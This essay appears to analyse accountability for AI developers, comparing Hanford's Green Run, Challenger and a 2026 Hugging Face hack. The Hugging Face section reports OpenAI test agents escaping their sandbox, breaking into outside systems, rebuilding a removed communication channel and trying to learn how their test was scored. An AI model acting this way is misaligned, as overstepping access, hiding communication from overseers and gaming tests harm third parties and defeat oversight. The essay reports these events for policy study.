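| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | D | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | No |
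| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | No |

The panel is a definite forum that can ask questions and pass judgement, but it cannot make anybody answer. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said it had contacted Mistral "many, many times" without a reply to its survey, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral said the index did not suit its approach, which is to let users download and modify its models.

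Bad grades seem to have little effect on the companies. Of the eight that were also graded the previous winter, only Meta improved, and four did worse. The grades average the opinions of seven people, some of them prominent campaigners for regulation, so a small change means little. The panel also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. These changes are easier to verify, and the companies made them knowing that the panel would mark them down.

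The same panel could not grade a classified project, because it relies on published documents and the companies' replies. Campaigners have had more success against state projects whose effects they could measure themselves. In the late 1950s, scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting children's milk teeth to test for strontium-90, a radioactive substance in the fallout from nuclear tests, and found growing amounts of it. Public alarm about fallout, along with fear of war after the Cuban missile crisis, helped persuade the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to agree in 1963 to stop testing above ground. An AI model might leave no evidence that outsiders could find unless it leaked or malfunctioned.

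### Polls and local votes

In polls that Wiblin cites, 67 per cent of Americans say that AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent say too slowly, and four in five want the government to keep safety rules even if they delay development. A company can learn from a poll that people are unhappy, but respondents cannot use it to question or penalise the company.

Polls put pressure on AI developers mainly by influencing politicians. After the November 2026 elections, more than half of voters told pollsters that AI and data centres had been a major or crucial factor in their vote, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). Wiblin more cautiously ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against the Republicans.

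Voters could also decide directly on data centres. According to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), communities in ten states voted on 41 local measures on 3 November and favoured new limits in 40. Other counts of successful restrictions range from 33 (Landes) to 44 (Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections*, 2026). The industry's only victory was in Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. Mother Jones reports that 77 per cent of voters opposed the data centres and that citizens, not officials, started more than half of the measures. A campaign group estimates that the industry and its allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

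Many of the limits cap a new data centre's electricity use at 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. One of the strictest, in Kansas, imposes a ten-year ban on centres that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day, and only another public vote can reverse it, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026).

These votes have more force than any other public action against AI companies. The voters are a definite forum with legal power, and a company that loses cannot build what it planned. But the companies did not have to explain themselves to voters, who were mostly deciding about electricity bills, noise and water. Landes argues that little can be inferred about AI research from the results, and the evidence supports him, since a town cannot vote on which model a company trains. Companies can also build elsewhere, and state law often protects projects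 that already have permission. National Law Review adds that existing data centres may become more valuable as new ones become harder to build, so the limits could benefit companies that already own them.

A state AGI project could avoid these votes, because local planning rules generally do not bind the federal government. In 1943 the army took over the farming towns of Hanford and White Bluffs in Washington State to build a plutonium plant, and gave many residents about a month to leave. They could go to court over the price of their land, but the army would not tell them what it wanted the land for, and they found out only when the public did, in August 1945.

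## What do past failures show about who was held to account?

The families the army moved out of Hanford learned the plant's purpose in August 1945, but people still living downwind did not learn until 1986 that its operators had deliberately released radioactive gas over them in the Green Run. Hanford was a secret state project. The space shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986, was part of a state project that worked largely in public, and the 2026 hacking of Hugging Face began inside a private lab. The three cases differ in who found out and when, who could demand an explanation, and what followed.

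### The Green Run, 1949

After the first Soviet nuclear test, in August 1949, the US Air Force wanted to find Soviet plutonium factories by detecting the gases they gave off. It had tried this at Hanford in March, but the plant's exhaust had become so clean that the aircraft lost track of it within two miles. On 25 October, representatives of the Air Force, the Atomic Energy Commission and General Electric, the contractor that ran the plant, agreed on a plan to release more of the gases.

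On the night of 2 December, staff dissolved uranium fuel that had cooled for 16 days instead of the usual 90 or more, so less of its radioactivity had decayed. They also left the scrubbers off, which normally removed about 90 per cent of the radioactive iodine from the exhaust. According to GAO's *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), the plant released about 7,800 curies of radioactive iodine, nearly twice what the planners had predicted. The weather was worse than the plan required, and the cloud hung over the area for days. Some animals' thyroid glands held up to 80 times Hanford's own limit for iodine, and nobody warned the residents.

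It is still unclear who decided to go ahead in that weather. One contractor official told GAO that the contractor's staff had judged the conditions acceptable. Another remembered that the Commission had not wanted to proceed and that the Air Force had made the decision. A forum could probably have settled the question if it had asked at the time, but by the 1990s old memories had added to the problem of many hands.

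Hanford's own health staff came closest to holding anyone to account. Their chief, Herbert Parker, wrote that month that the risk had been "negligible" but that his staff would resist a repeat. He did not know that children could absorb radioactive iodine from the milk of cows that had grazed on contaminated grass. A colleague said decades later that Parker would have objected strongly if he had known.

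The Commission had a legal duty to keep the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy informed, but it is unclear whether anyone told the committee about the Green Run. The public found out because activists asked for documents, and in February 1986 the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages about Hanford's early years. Reporters and residents noticed the odd name in them. Senator John Glenn then asked GAO to look for similar cases, and it found 12 more. Researchers at the Defense and Energy Departments later raised the total to several hundred secret releases between 1944 and the 1960s, according to the 1995 report of the presidential Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE).

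Some secret programmes had checks that looked independent. In 1949 the army set up a panel of outside experts to review the safety of its radiological weapons tests in Utah. ACHRE thought the panel had dealt with serious health questions responsibly. But the panel's chairman, Joseph Hamilton, was enthusiastic about the weapons. He worried that uranium prospectors with Geiger counters might stumble on the test site, and proposed a low-key public announcement, but officials refused.

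#### What followed

Nobody appears to have been punished for the Green Run. Hanford's neighbours began suing in the late 1980s, and a case against five of the plant's early contractors eventually included as many as 5,000 people. Only six had their claims heard by a jury, which in 2005 awarded a total of $545,000 to two people with thyroid cancer, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Hanford downwinders legal battle is closing*. The others dropped their claims, lost them or accepted confidential settlements, and the case ended in 2015. The contractors probably did not bear the cost, because the government had promised to cover them, as WC Monitor explains.

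These suits covered all the iodine Hanford released, only about 1 per cent of which came from the Green Run. The low payments may also reflect weak evidence of harm, since a federal study that cost more than $20 million found no increase in thyroid disease among people who had lived downwind as children. ACHRE doubted that residents would believe any such finding, however good the research, because the government that paid for it had long deceived them. The committee judged that the secrecy and later dishonesty had probably done more damage than the radiation, according to AIP's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments* (1995).

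Secrecy was a side effect of military work, but it was also a way for officials to avoid legal accountability. Goodman, who studied the releases for the committee, writes that the Atomic Energy Commission's insurance branch gained a formal role in deciding what to declassify, to protect the Commission and its officials from lawsuits.

ACHRE accepted that the purpose of the Green Run had to stay secret. But it distinguished between hiding why a risk is taken, hiding the technology behind it, and hiding the risk itself. The government often warned people of upcoming bomb tests without telling them how the bombs worked. A secret AI project could likewise tell a hospital to expect a dangerous test on a certain day without describing the model. ACHRE gave a "qualified yes" when asked whether another Green Run was possible, because a government could cite national security to avoid public environmental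 reviews. GAO testified the next year that environmental oversight of classified federal sites was limited, although agencies had rarely asked the president to exempt them from the law.

### Challenger, 1986

Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, and all seven people on board died. The launch was on live television, so the public learned of the failure at the same time as NASA's managers.

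The causes took a few weeks longer to emerge. Six days after the accident, President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers, a former secretary of state. On 9 February, *The New York Times* reported that NASA staff had warned the previous year about the O-rings, rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. At a closed session the next day, Allan McDonald stood up uninvited and told the commissioners that his employer, Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had advised against launching in the cold. The commission's report, published in June, found that a seal had failed and that the senior officials who approved the launch had not known of the engineers' objections.

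NASA could hardly refuse to cooperate, because it answered to the president who had appointed the commission. Congress held its own inquiry, so the two forums checked each other as well as NASA. A House committee partly disagreed with the commission and put more of the blame on years of poor technical judgement.

The consequences were substantial but fell mostly on the organisations. The shuttles did not fly again for 32 months, while NASA redesigned the joint. Several managers retired or moved, and prosecutors charged nobody. Morton Thiokol accepted a $10 million cut in its fee. Four of the families settled for a total of about $7.7 million, and the company and the government shared the cost. The pilot's widow sued the government and lost, because her husband had been a naval officer on duty. Thiokol removed McDonald from his job after he testified, and gave him a senior job again only after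 members of Congress objected.

All this happened after seven people had died. Before the accident, NASA had defended its budget in Congress every year and had an outside safety panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three astronauts in 1967. Neither Congress nor the panel had identified the seals as the danger. The information was in NASA's files, and very little of it was secret, but nobody outside the agency knew to ask about it.

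### Three explanations of the launch

On the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers told NASA managers by telephone that the seals might not work in the cold. They recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. The NASA managers sharply challenged this. Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then withdrew its objection.

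Romzek and Dubnick argue that NASA relied on professional accountability in the 1960s, with managers deferring to engineers. By the 1980s the agency had to satisfy politicians who wanted frequent, cheap flights, and it relied more on hierarchy and on supervising contractors. Engineers still had opinions, but managers who answered to their superiors for the schedule made the decisions. Romzek and Dubnick also thought the Rogers Commission's inquiry into the Challenger disaster was too narrow, and warned that the resulting reforms would move NASA even further from professional accountability.

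The sociologist Diane Vaughan came to a different view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), after years in the archives. Engineers first found damage to a seal in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight. The seal was not supposed to be damaged, but they analysed it, concluded that the joint had enough margin, and flew again. They did the same when worse damage appeared. Each decision went through the proper reviews and made the next one easier. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance", and she argued that the people involved mostly followed the rules.

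Professional standards even worked against the engineers on the night before the launch. NASA expected numerical evidence, and the engineers could not prove their well-founded worry with the data they had. The coldest launch had produced the worst leak of hot gas past a seal, but a launch at 75°F had also produced a leak, so the link with temperature looked weak.

The political scientist Larry Heimann looked instead at the structure of approval. In the *American Political Science Review* in 1993, he pointed out that NASA could make two opposite mistakes: launching an unsafe shuttle or delaying a safe one. Changing the structure of approval can make one mistake less likely but the other more likely. As a hypothetical example, suppose two reviewers work independently, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time in either direction.

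| | Chance of launching an unsafe shuttle | Chance of delaying a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Both must approve | 1 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Either can approve | 19 per cent | 1 per cent |

Delays are public and expensive, while a risk that has not yet caused an accident is invisible, so politicians push an agency towards the second row. Heimann argued that NASA had drifted that way since the Apollo programme. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers are independent. NASA had several levels of review on paper, but the upper levels depended on what the lower ones chose to pass on, so the upper levels added much less protection than calculated.

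Vaughan's account has the best evidence, and it weakens Romzek and Dubnick's. If engineers had been accepting damaged seals for four years, more deference to them might not have saved the crew. Romzek and Dubnick's account is stronger on the final telephone call, when the engineers did object and managers overruled them. Heimann's argument is compatible with both, and it explains why a single well-founded doubt was not enough to stop the launch.

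The loss of a second shuttle partly tests Romzek and Dubnick's warning about the reforms that followed the first. NASA added safety offices and reviews after the Challenger accident in 1986, then came under pressure to save money again. In 2003 Columbia broke up during re-entry because a piece of foam had damaged its wing at launch. Foam had fallen off on many earlier flights, and managers had come to see it as a maintenance problem. The investigators saw the resemblance to Challenger and recommended an engineering authority independent of the people responsible for the schedule. The accident seems to support Romzek and Dubnick's warning, but it also seems to support Vaughan's explanation of how people get used to a danger.

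### Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. It had reduced the models' usual safeguards and ran them in an environment it intended to seal off from the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, where they remained active for about two and a half days. No human directed the individual steps. Hugging Face found that they had reached five customer datasets, all apparently related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

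The public learned of the attack from its victim, Hugging Face, which disclosed it on 16 July, three days after it ended, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that they were probably its own and said so the next day. The admission was quick, but the trouble had begun in May, when OpenAI's engineers missed what the first signs meant. After the company removed a message board that the agents had been using to communicate, the agents built another within days. OpenAI saw a warning sign, dealt with it and carried on, roughly as NASA did with its seals, although OpenAI had much less time, two months, to get used to the problem.

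On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report, and three outsiders published their own. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

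The scope of the inquiry seems a bigger limitation than the short time the three investigators had on OpenAI's premises, which Congressional Democrats complained about. Wijk and colleagues examined the period from 26 June to 13 July, which leaves out the first signs in May, and they set out to understand the models' behaviour. They did that well, but accountability in Bovens's sense concerns the conduct of the actor, here OpenAI. The Rogers Commission asked managers why they had approved the Challenger launch. Nobody independent has publicly asked OpenAI's managers the equivalent questions and got answers.

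METR has since asked for outside investigators to have more access, so that they can interview staff, see complete records and rerun the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Some readers were blunter about the August inquiry. One, commenting on a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, blamed OpenAI for the inquiry's terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that US transport accident investigators get, by law if necessary.

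A panel of scientists established by the UN General Assembly published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could keep control of more capable systems. The panel can study and advise, but OpenAI is not required to answer to it.

Soon after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic voluntarily searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Bovens hopes accountability will produce this kind of learning, and here it happened because one company's failure had become public.

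#### Pauses and penalties

On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 20 September another agent got out during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. California's attorney general alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours. Within days the company announced a wider pause, covering nearly all work in which its most capable models use tools, and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

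These pauses probably cost OpenAI a good deal, and they came much sooner than any court could have acted. But OpenAI decided when they began, what they covered and how much safety was enough to end them. NASA's shuttles, by contrast, stayed grounded until the agency had answered to a commission, Congress and a panel of outside engineers who reviewed the new joint.

Official forums have moved more slowly. Fifteen state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, told OpenAI in early August to preserve everything related to the attack (MLex, *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials*, 2026). A public-interest law group sued on 29 September (Lotz, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, 2026). The group wants a court order to prevent a repeat, and OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*, 2026). California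 filed a larger suit in November that would require OpenAI to introduce monitoring and secure testing environments (Engadget, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, 2026). By early December, no court or regulator appeared to have penalised the company.

California's investigators obtained the most important new fact, the full number of times that OpenAI had lost control of its agents. The total was more than 80, though IBTimes UK notes that this does not mean 80 successful attacks. The public account was incomplete until investigators with legal powers asked for the total.

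### Openness or ownership?

| | Green Run | Challenger | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of project | State, secret | State, largely open | Private |
| When the public learned | After 36 years | At once | After three days |
| First full official or independent account of who did what | 1995, with gaps | After four months | None yet |
| Who could demand an explanation | At the time, at most a few cleared legislators | A presidential commission, Congress, the families in court | Attorneys general, congressional committees, courts |
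| What followed | Small awards and settlements, decades later | A 32-month halt, lost jobs, settlements | Pauses that OpenAI chose, and lawsuits that are still open |

The government owned both Hanford and the shuttles, but the two projects are at opposite ends of the table. It hid a failure at Hanford for 36 years and exposed a shuttle failure in four months. Openness explains that difference much better than ownership does.

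Private ownership does not guarantee openness either. In 1984 DuPont, which had been Hanford's wartime contractor, found a chemical used in making Teflon in the tap water near its plant in West Virginia. It did not tell the people drinking the water, who found out about 16 years later, after a farmer's lawsuit forced the company to hand over its files. Hanford's neighbours waited more than twice as long. The compensation was also very different, with DuPont and a company it had spun off agreeing in 2017 to pay about $671 million to some 3,550 people. A company can hide information, but it cannot classify it, and a determined lawyer can obtain its files.

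Ownership matters more once a failure is known. Reagan could order an inquiry into NASA within a week, and NASA had to open its files and make its managers available. No official has had that authority over OpenAI, and after five months the most detailed independent account covers two and a half weeks and includes little about the company's decisions. State ownership seems to widen the range of outcomes, because the same government can compel a full account or forbid one. A state AGI project might well be more accountable than a private lab if it were as open as the shuttle programme, but it would more likely resemble Hanford, because the reasons for secrecy are nearly the same.

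Three cases cannot establish any of this firmly. Challenger killed seven people on television, and nobody is known to have died from the Green Run or the Hugging Face attack, so the forums had very different reasons to act. The Green Run took place in 1949, before the Freedom of Information Act and the Environmental Protection Agency existed. The Hugging Face lawsuits might end in heavy penalties. Any choice of cases is also biased, because a secret failure can be studied only if someone reveals it. Since the Green Run was revealed, it may be one of the better outcomes among secret failures.

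Nor do the cases show that more accountability would have prevented the failures. For that, experiments are more useful.

### When accountability improves decisions

Psychologists usually test accountability by asking people to make a judgement and telling some of them that they will have to justify it to somebody. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed these experiments in the *Psychological Bulletin* in 1999. They found that accountability makes people think harder only under particular conditions, and that thinking harder does not always improve their judgement.

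People think most self-critically when they know, before forming an opinion, that they will answer to an audience

- whose own views they do not know,
- that cares about accuracy,
- that cares about how they decided more than about the result,
- that is reasonably well informed, and
- that has a legitimate reason to ask.

People who must explain themselves to an audience tend to say what they know it wants to hear. If they learn only after committing to a position that they will have to explain it, they tend to look for reasons why they were right. Accountability can also make people worse at a task. In a 1978 experiment by Sharon Adelberg and Daniel Batson, people shared out financial aid that was too small to meet everyone's needs. Those who had to justify their choices spread the money so thinly that it did less good.

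Thiokol's managers met hardly any of the conditions on the night before the launch. Their audience was their biggest customer, which had made its preference plain and cared about the schedule. OpenAI's reply to Congress in August fits the other pattern, in which an explanation is written afterward to defend decisions already made. A forum that wants better decisions about releasing a model would do well to announce its questions before the training run and not reveal which answer it hopes for.

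The advice to judge process more than results has not held up completely. In a 2017 study, Welton Chang, Tetlock and others randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to different kinds of accountability during a ten-month tournament. Forecasters held accountable for their accuracy did better than those held accountable for their methods, and the gap grew over time, though the second group was better at sharing what it knew. But forecasters find out fairly soon whether they were right, and can adjust. A lab that is careless about a catastrophic risk may get good results for years, as NASA did for 24 shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster, so judging it by results could reinforce its carelessness.

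Most of these experiments involved students or volunteers. In 2019, Marija Aleksovska and two colleagues reviewed five decades of such research and found that little of it came from public organisations. Economists have run or made use of some larger experiments on real governments, mostly about corruption, where outcomes can be counted.

Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 road projects in Indonesian villages. In some villages, the government raised the chance of an official audit from about 4 per cent to 100 per cent. Engineers later dug up samples of the roads to estimate how much money had disappeared. The threat of an audit cut the missing share by about eight percentage points, but inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

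Brazil's federal government chose municipalities by lottery, audited their spending and published the results. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found that voters punished mayors whose audits had revealed corruption before an election, and punished them more where a local radio station could spread the news. The full effect required both the audit and the radio station, which is a reason to doubt that redacted audits of AI labs will do much on their own.

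Neither experiment involved a technology that the auditors themselves found hard to understand. An engineer can dig up a road and weigh the gravel.

### Too many forums

Adding forums has drawbacks. Jonathan Koppell (2005) studied ICANN, the organisation that manages the internet's domain names, and concluded that it suffered from "multiple accountabilities disorder". It tried to follow its rules, obey its overseers and please its users all at once, and satisfied none of them. Government projects in the United States are especially prone to this problem. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks complained that the leaders of the new Department of Homeland Security had to appear before 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress.

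Some duplication is worthwhile. Bovens and Thomas Schillemans have argued that overlapping forums make accountability more reliable, because one may notice what another misses. As with Heimann's arithmetic, this holds only if the forums are independent and each finds out something for itself. The House committee and the Rogers Commission met this condition when they investigated the Challenger accident.

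OpenAI has faced many forums since July, but that is hard to call overload because the company could answer both the congressional Democrats and California's attorney general largely with material that was already public. A single inquiry with the access Rogers had would have made more work for OpenAI's managers and revealed more to everyone else.

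## Would state or shared control make AI development more accountable?

People who want the government to take over AI development usually expect it to be accountable to the public afterwards. Hanford, the plutonium plant the US government built during the Second World War, is a reason to doubt this. But a government could design an AGI project very differently from a wartime weapons plant, or share control with companies or other countries instead of owning everything. Supporters of these plans tend to say more about who should own the systems than about who could question the people running them.

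### Three arguments for public control

The most ambitious case comes from *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research group that studies how societies might handle very advanced AI. Whoever governs the first AGI project decides what values and instructions its systems follow. If those systems could rapidly design better ones, the project might soon be able to automate nearly the whole economy, build an army and disarm other countries. Its governing board would then effectively be a world government. Forethought considers this speculative but plausible enough to plan for.

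A company's directors and shareholders would be poorly suited to governing the world. The chief executive might outwit them, collude with them or, once the company's AI systems were powerful enough, ignore them. Even if the largest shareholders kept control, they would represent a small part of society. Democracies at least have experience of limiting political power, and people accept their right to govern. Forethought also expects the government to step in eventually, and would prefer a planned project to a hurried one.

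All this assumes that voters keep control of the government that runs the project, and Forethought itself gives a good reason to doubt this. It argues that a private company is the least likely of the possible owners to end up ruling the world, because its government can watch it and, if necessary, take it over by force, while nobody has that power over a government. Forethought therefore wants a coalition of democracies to run the project, so that the others could resist if one became authoritarian. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, so that none could gain votes by using AI to multiply its population, and the members would renegotiate the arrangement after some years. Forethought offers these suggestions tentatively and accepts that other considerations might outweigh them.

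In *Build AI by the People, for the People*, published on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier proposes that Congress fund a public research programme, guided by experts in federal agencies, to build language models that anyone could use. He thinks buying models from companies would not be enough, because officials would still not know how they were trained. He admits that public models might be worse and that the government is not perfectly open, but he trusts the technology companies less.

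Schneier assumes that political oversight would keep a public AI programme working for the public. That is plausible, since models that anyone can use need little secrecy, and legislators, journalists and rival scientists could examine them. It is less clear that the government could keep up with private developers. Schneier put the computing cost of training a competitive model at upwards of $100 million, a tiny fraction of what Anthropic alone has since committed to spending. If the public programme fell behind, the most dangerous systems would remain under private control.

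In August 2026 he went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security. He proposed that the government nationalize the companies only if investors gave up on them, and then return them to their original purposes. Anthropic's successful share listing in November made such a loss of investor support look unlikely.

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take over AI companies now. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of a few untrustworthy owners, and writes that people outside the labs cannot tell whether the staff are building something that could wipe out humanity or exaggerating to impress investors. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he adds that the owners should get nothing, and that the government could use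 the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry for national defence.

A US government takeover of AI developers would depend on the courts. The Constitution requires just compensation when the government takes private property, and Truman lost in court after he seized the steel mills in 1952. Congress let the Defense Production Act's powers to requisition property lapse the next year. Something close to a takeover may still be possible. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) explains in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that officials could use the Act to make companies accept government contracts and to control the supply of computing power, which might leave too little for anyone else to train a frontier model. She notes that lawyers dispute how far the Act allows this, especially without approval from Congress or a court.

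Ackerman is right that outsiders cannot see enough of what AI developers do, but changing who owns the developers would not fix that. The officials who took over would decide what to publish, and at the end of 2026 they would work for Donald Trump, who opposes binding rules on AI.

### Concentrated power

Plans for a state project usually involve merging the Western labs into one. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine what a merger would do. It would remove the project's rivals, who are best able to recognise malpractice and have the most to gain from exposing it. The project would feel less pressure to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker ones. Because the president's time is limited, a single project would probably also work much more closely with the White House than several companies could.

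Hadshar and Davidson think a government-run AI project would make a coup easier. Someone might, for example, secretly train the systems to be loyal to one person, and with fewer independent experts, it might go unnoticed. The government could reduce this risk by writing limits into the project's rules or letting many companies sell services based on its models. But it could later reverse either policy, whereas companies can't opt out of the competition that limits them.

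Hadshar and Davidson are much less sure about the overall balance. A single project would probably reduce racing between Western companies, and it might protect its models better. It might also provoke China into moving faster or trying harder to steal the models. They call centralisation "probably net bad", mainly because of concentrated power, but they describe this as a best guess and say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

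Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, opposes government control of AI in any form. His *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, which is outright ownership, from "soft" nationalisation, which covers government shareholdings and profit-sharing deals. He argues that officials would have to decide which companies deserved support and which technical approaches to develop, and he expects less competition, fewer new ideas and more cronyism. He would rather have broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

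Most of Thierer's case is about innovation, but his point about cronyism bears directly on accountability. Once officials choose the winners, a company gains more by pleasing them than by convincing customers or a regulator. His alternative relies on competition to discipline companies, which works poorly for harms to people who are not customers, so accountability would depend heavily on how strict his general rules would be.

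A government that controlled AI development might also be too lenient in judging its own work. The Atomic Energy Commission's enthusiasm for the reactors it regulated, and evidence that regulators fine public power plants less often than private ones, suggest that this concern is justified. An independent regulator could help, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss both the project's director and the regulator. Voters would then be judging the developer and its overseer in a single vote for president.

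### Who is in charge, and how many projects are there?

Forethought prefers a government project in one note and is wary of a single project in another. These positions are compatible because whether a government or a company should be in charge is a separate question from how many projects there should be. History has examples of both government and company control, with one project and with several.

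| | One project | Several projects |
|---|---|---|
| Government in charge | The Manhattan Project | The nuclear weapons laboratories at Los Alamos and Livermore |
| Companies in charge | AT&T's long telephone monopoly in the United States | The frontier labs today |

In 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly to give Los Alamos a competitor. Both laboratories belonged to the government and worked in secret, but their physicists have reviewed each other's designs, and each laboratory has had a reason to find mistakes in the other's work. A government that took over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could likewise keep them separate. This would preserve some of the expert criticism that Hadshar and Davidson fear losing, but it would not remove the sovereign immunity and secrecy that come with government ownership.

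A single private project would still have shareholders, and injured people could still sue it. But its staff could not threaten to join a competitor, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023, and its customers could not switch to one.

A single project offers one advantage for accountability. A lab that breaks a safety promise today can blame its competitors, and Anthropic's policy allows that excuse. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a government with a single project could set one standard for when to pause, without worrying that a more careless company would overtake it. The project's director could still cite competition from China as an excuse.

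### Ways of sharing control

Few proposals fit neatly into that table, because most divide control between a government and private companies. The proposals differ in who gains or loses the power to ask questions.

| Arrangement | Forums it adds | Forums it removes or weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Soft nationalisation by contract: officials steer private companies through purchases, security rules and emergency powers | The purchasing department, with inspectors on site | The press, the courts and most legislators, where the work becomes secret |
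| Public stake: a government fund owns part of each company | Shareholders and directors who represent the public | Regulators, who might hesitate to reduce the fund's income |
| Allied partnership: several governments and companies run one project | The partner governments | Rival labs, and national courts if a treaty gives the project immunity |
| Open global investment: people and governments everywhere can buy shares in a private developer | Shareholders around the world | Politicians in the company's home country, who promise not to take it over |

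#### Control by contract

The US government owns no part of most defence contractors, but it has more say over them than over almost any other business. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examines whether AI companies might end up in the same position, and lists the ways the government influences contractors. It is their main buyer, grants security clearances, restricts exports and foreign investment, posts its own staff at their sites to check on production, and can order them to put its work first.

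Those officials are a real forum, because they can demand an explanation, reject it and hold back payment. But they work for the customer, so they will ask whether a system is on time, secure and up to specification. A company that builds exactly what the Pentagon wanted has satisfied them, even if the system harms other people.

Contractors also learn to influence their overseers by hiring former officials, lobbying, and spreading factories across the districts of important legislators. Bostrom thinks AI companies would find this harder because they employ few people for their size and may be blamed for job losses elsewhere. If so, they would be less likely than Boeing to capture the government and less able to resist a government that wanted to control them.

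Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that Washington would go further as AGI approached. His scenario, as Faster, Please!'s *AI anxiety and the 3+ confusions of Bernie Sanders* summarises it, has the labs and the big cloud companies voluntarily joining a consortium that the government organises for national security. Events in early 2026 suggested what might happen to a company that declined.

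#### Anthropic and the Defense Department

Anthropic had a contract with the Defense Department, and the military used its Claude models on classified networks. The company allowed most military uses, but not mass surveillance of Americans or weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involved. The department wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. It argued that Congress and the courts already set limits on the armed forces, and that a supplier should not add its own. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI makes possible, and that its models were not reliable enough to control weapons on their own.

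Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* cites a *Fortune* report that the Defense Department threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic refused to give in by his 27 February deadline. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI made its own agreement with the department within hours.

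Anthropic sued in March. Later that month a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, suspended the measures and found that they looked like punishment for publicly criticising the government. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case. Both rulings were interim. The White House accord that Anthropic signed in September does not settle who decides what the military may do with a model.

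During the dispute, Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* quoted Sam Altman as saying that it "might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely. The dispute could hardly have arisen if Claude had been a government project. An official who objected to surveillance could have resigned or gone to an inspector general, but could not have withheld the model, published the reasons and sued the department. Anthropic could do all three because it owned a model the government wanted.

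The department also had a point, because no voter chose Anthropic's limits, and another company might refuse to help with something that most voters wanted. People who value democratic control most should probably side with the department, provided that Congress has properly considered the uses, while those who mainly fear abuse of power will be glad that a company could refuse. The refusal gave fairly little protection, though, because OpenAI was ready to take over the work.

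#### A public stake

In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, to be paid in their own shares. A government fund would hold the shares, at first paying dividends to Americans and later also helping to fund services such as health care, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026). Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, notes that the government would also get voting shares, board seats and the power to "block decisions" that it considered bad for citizens.

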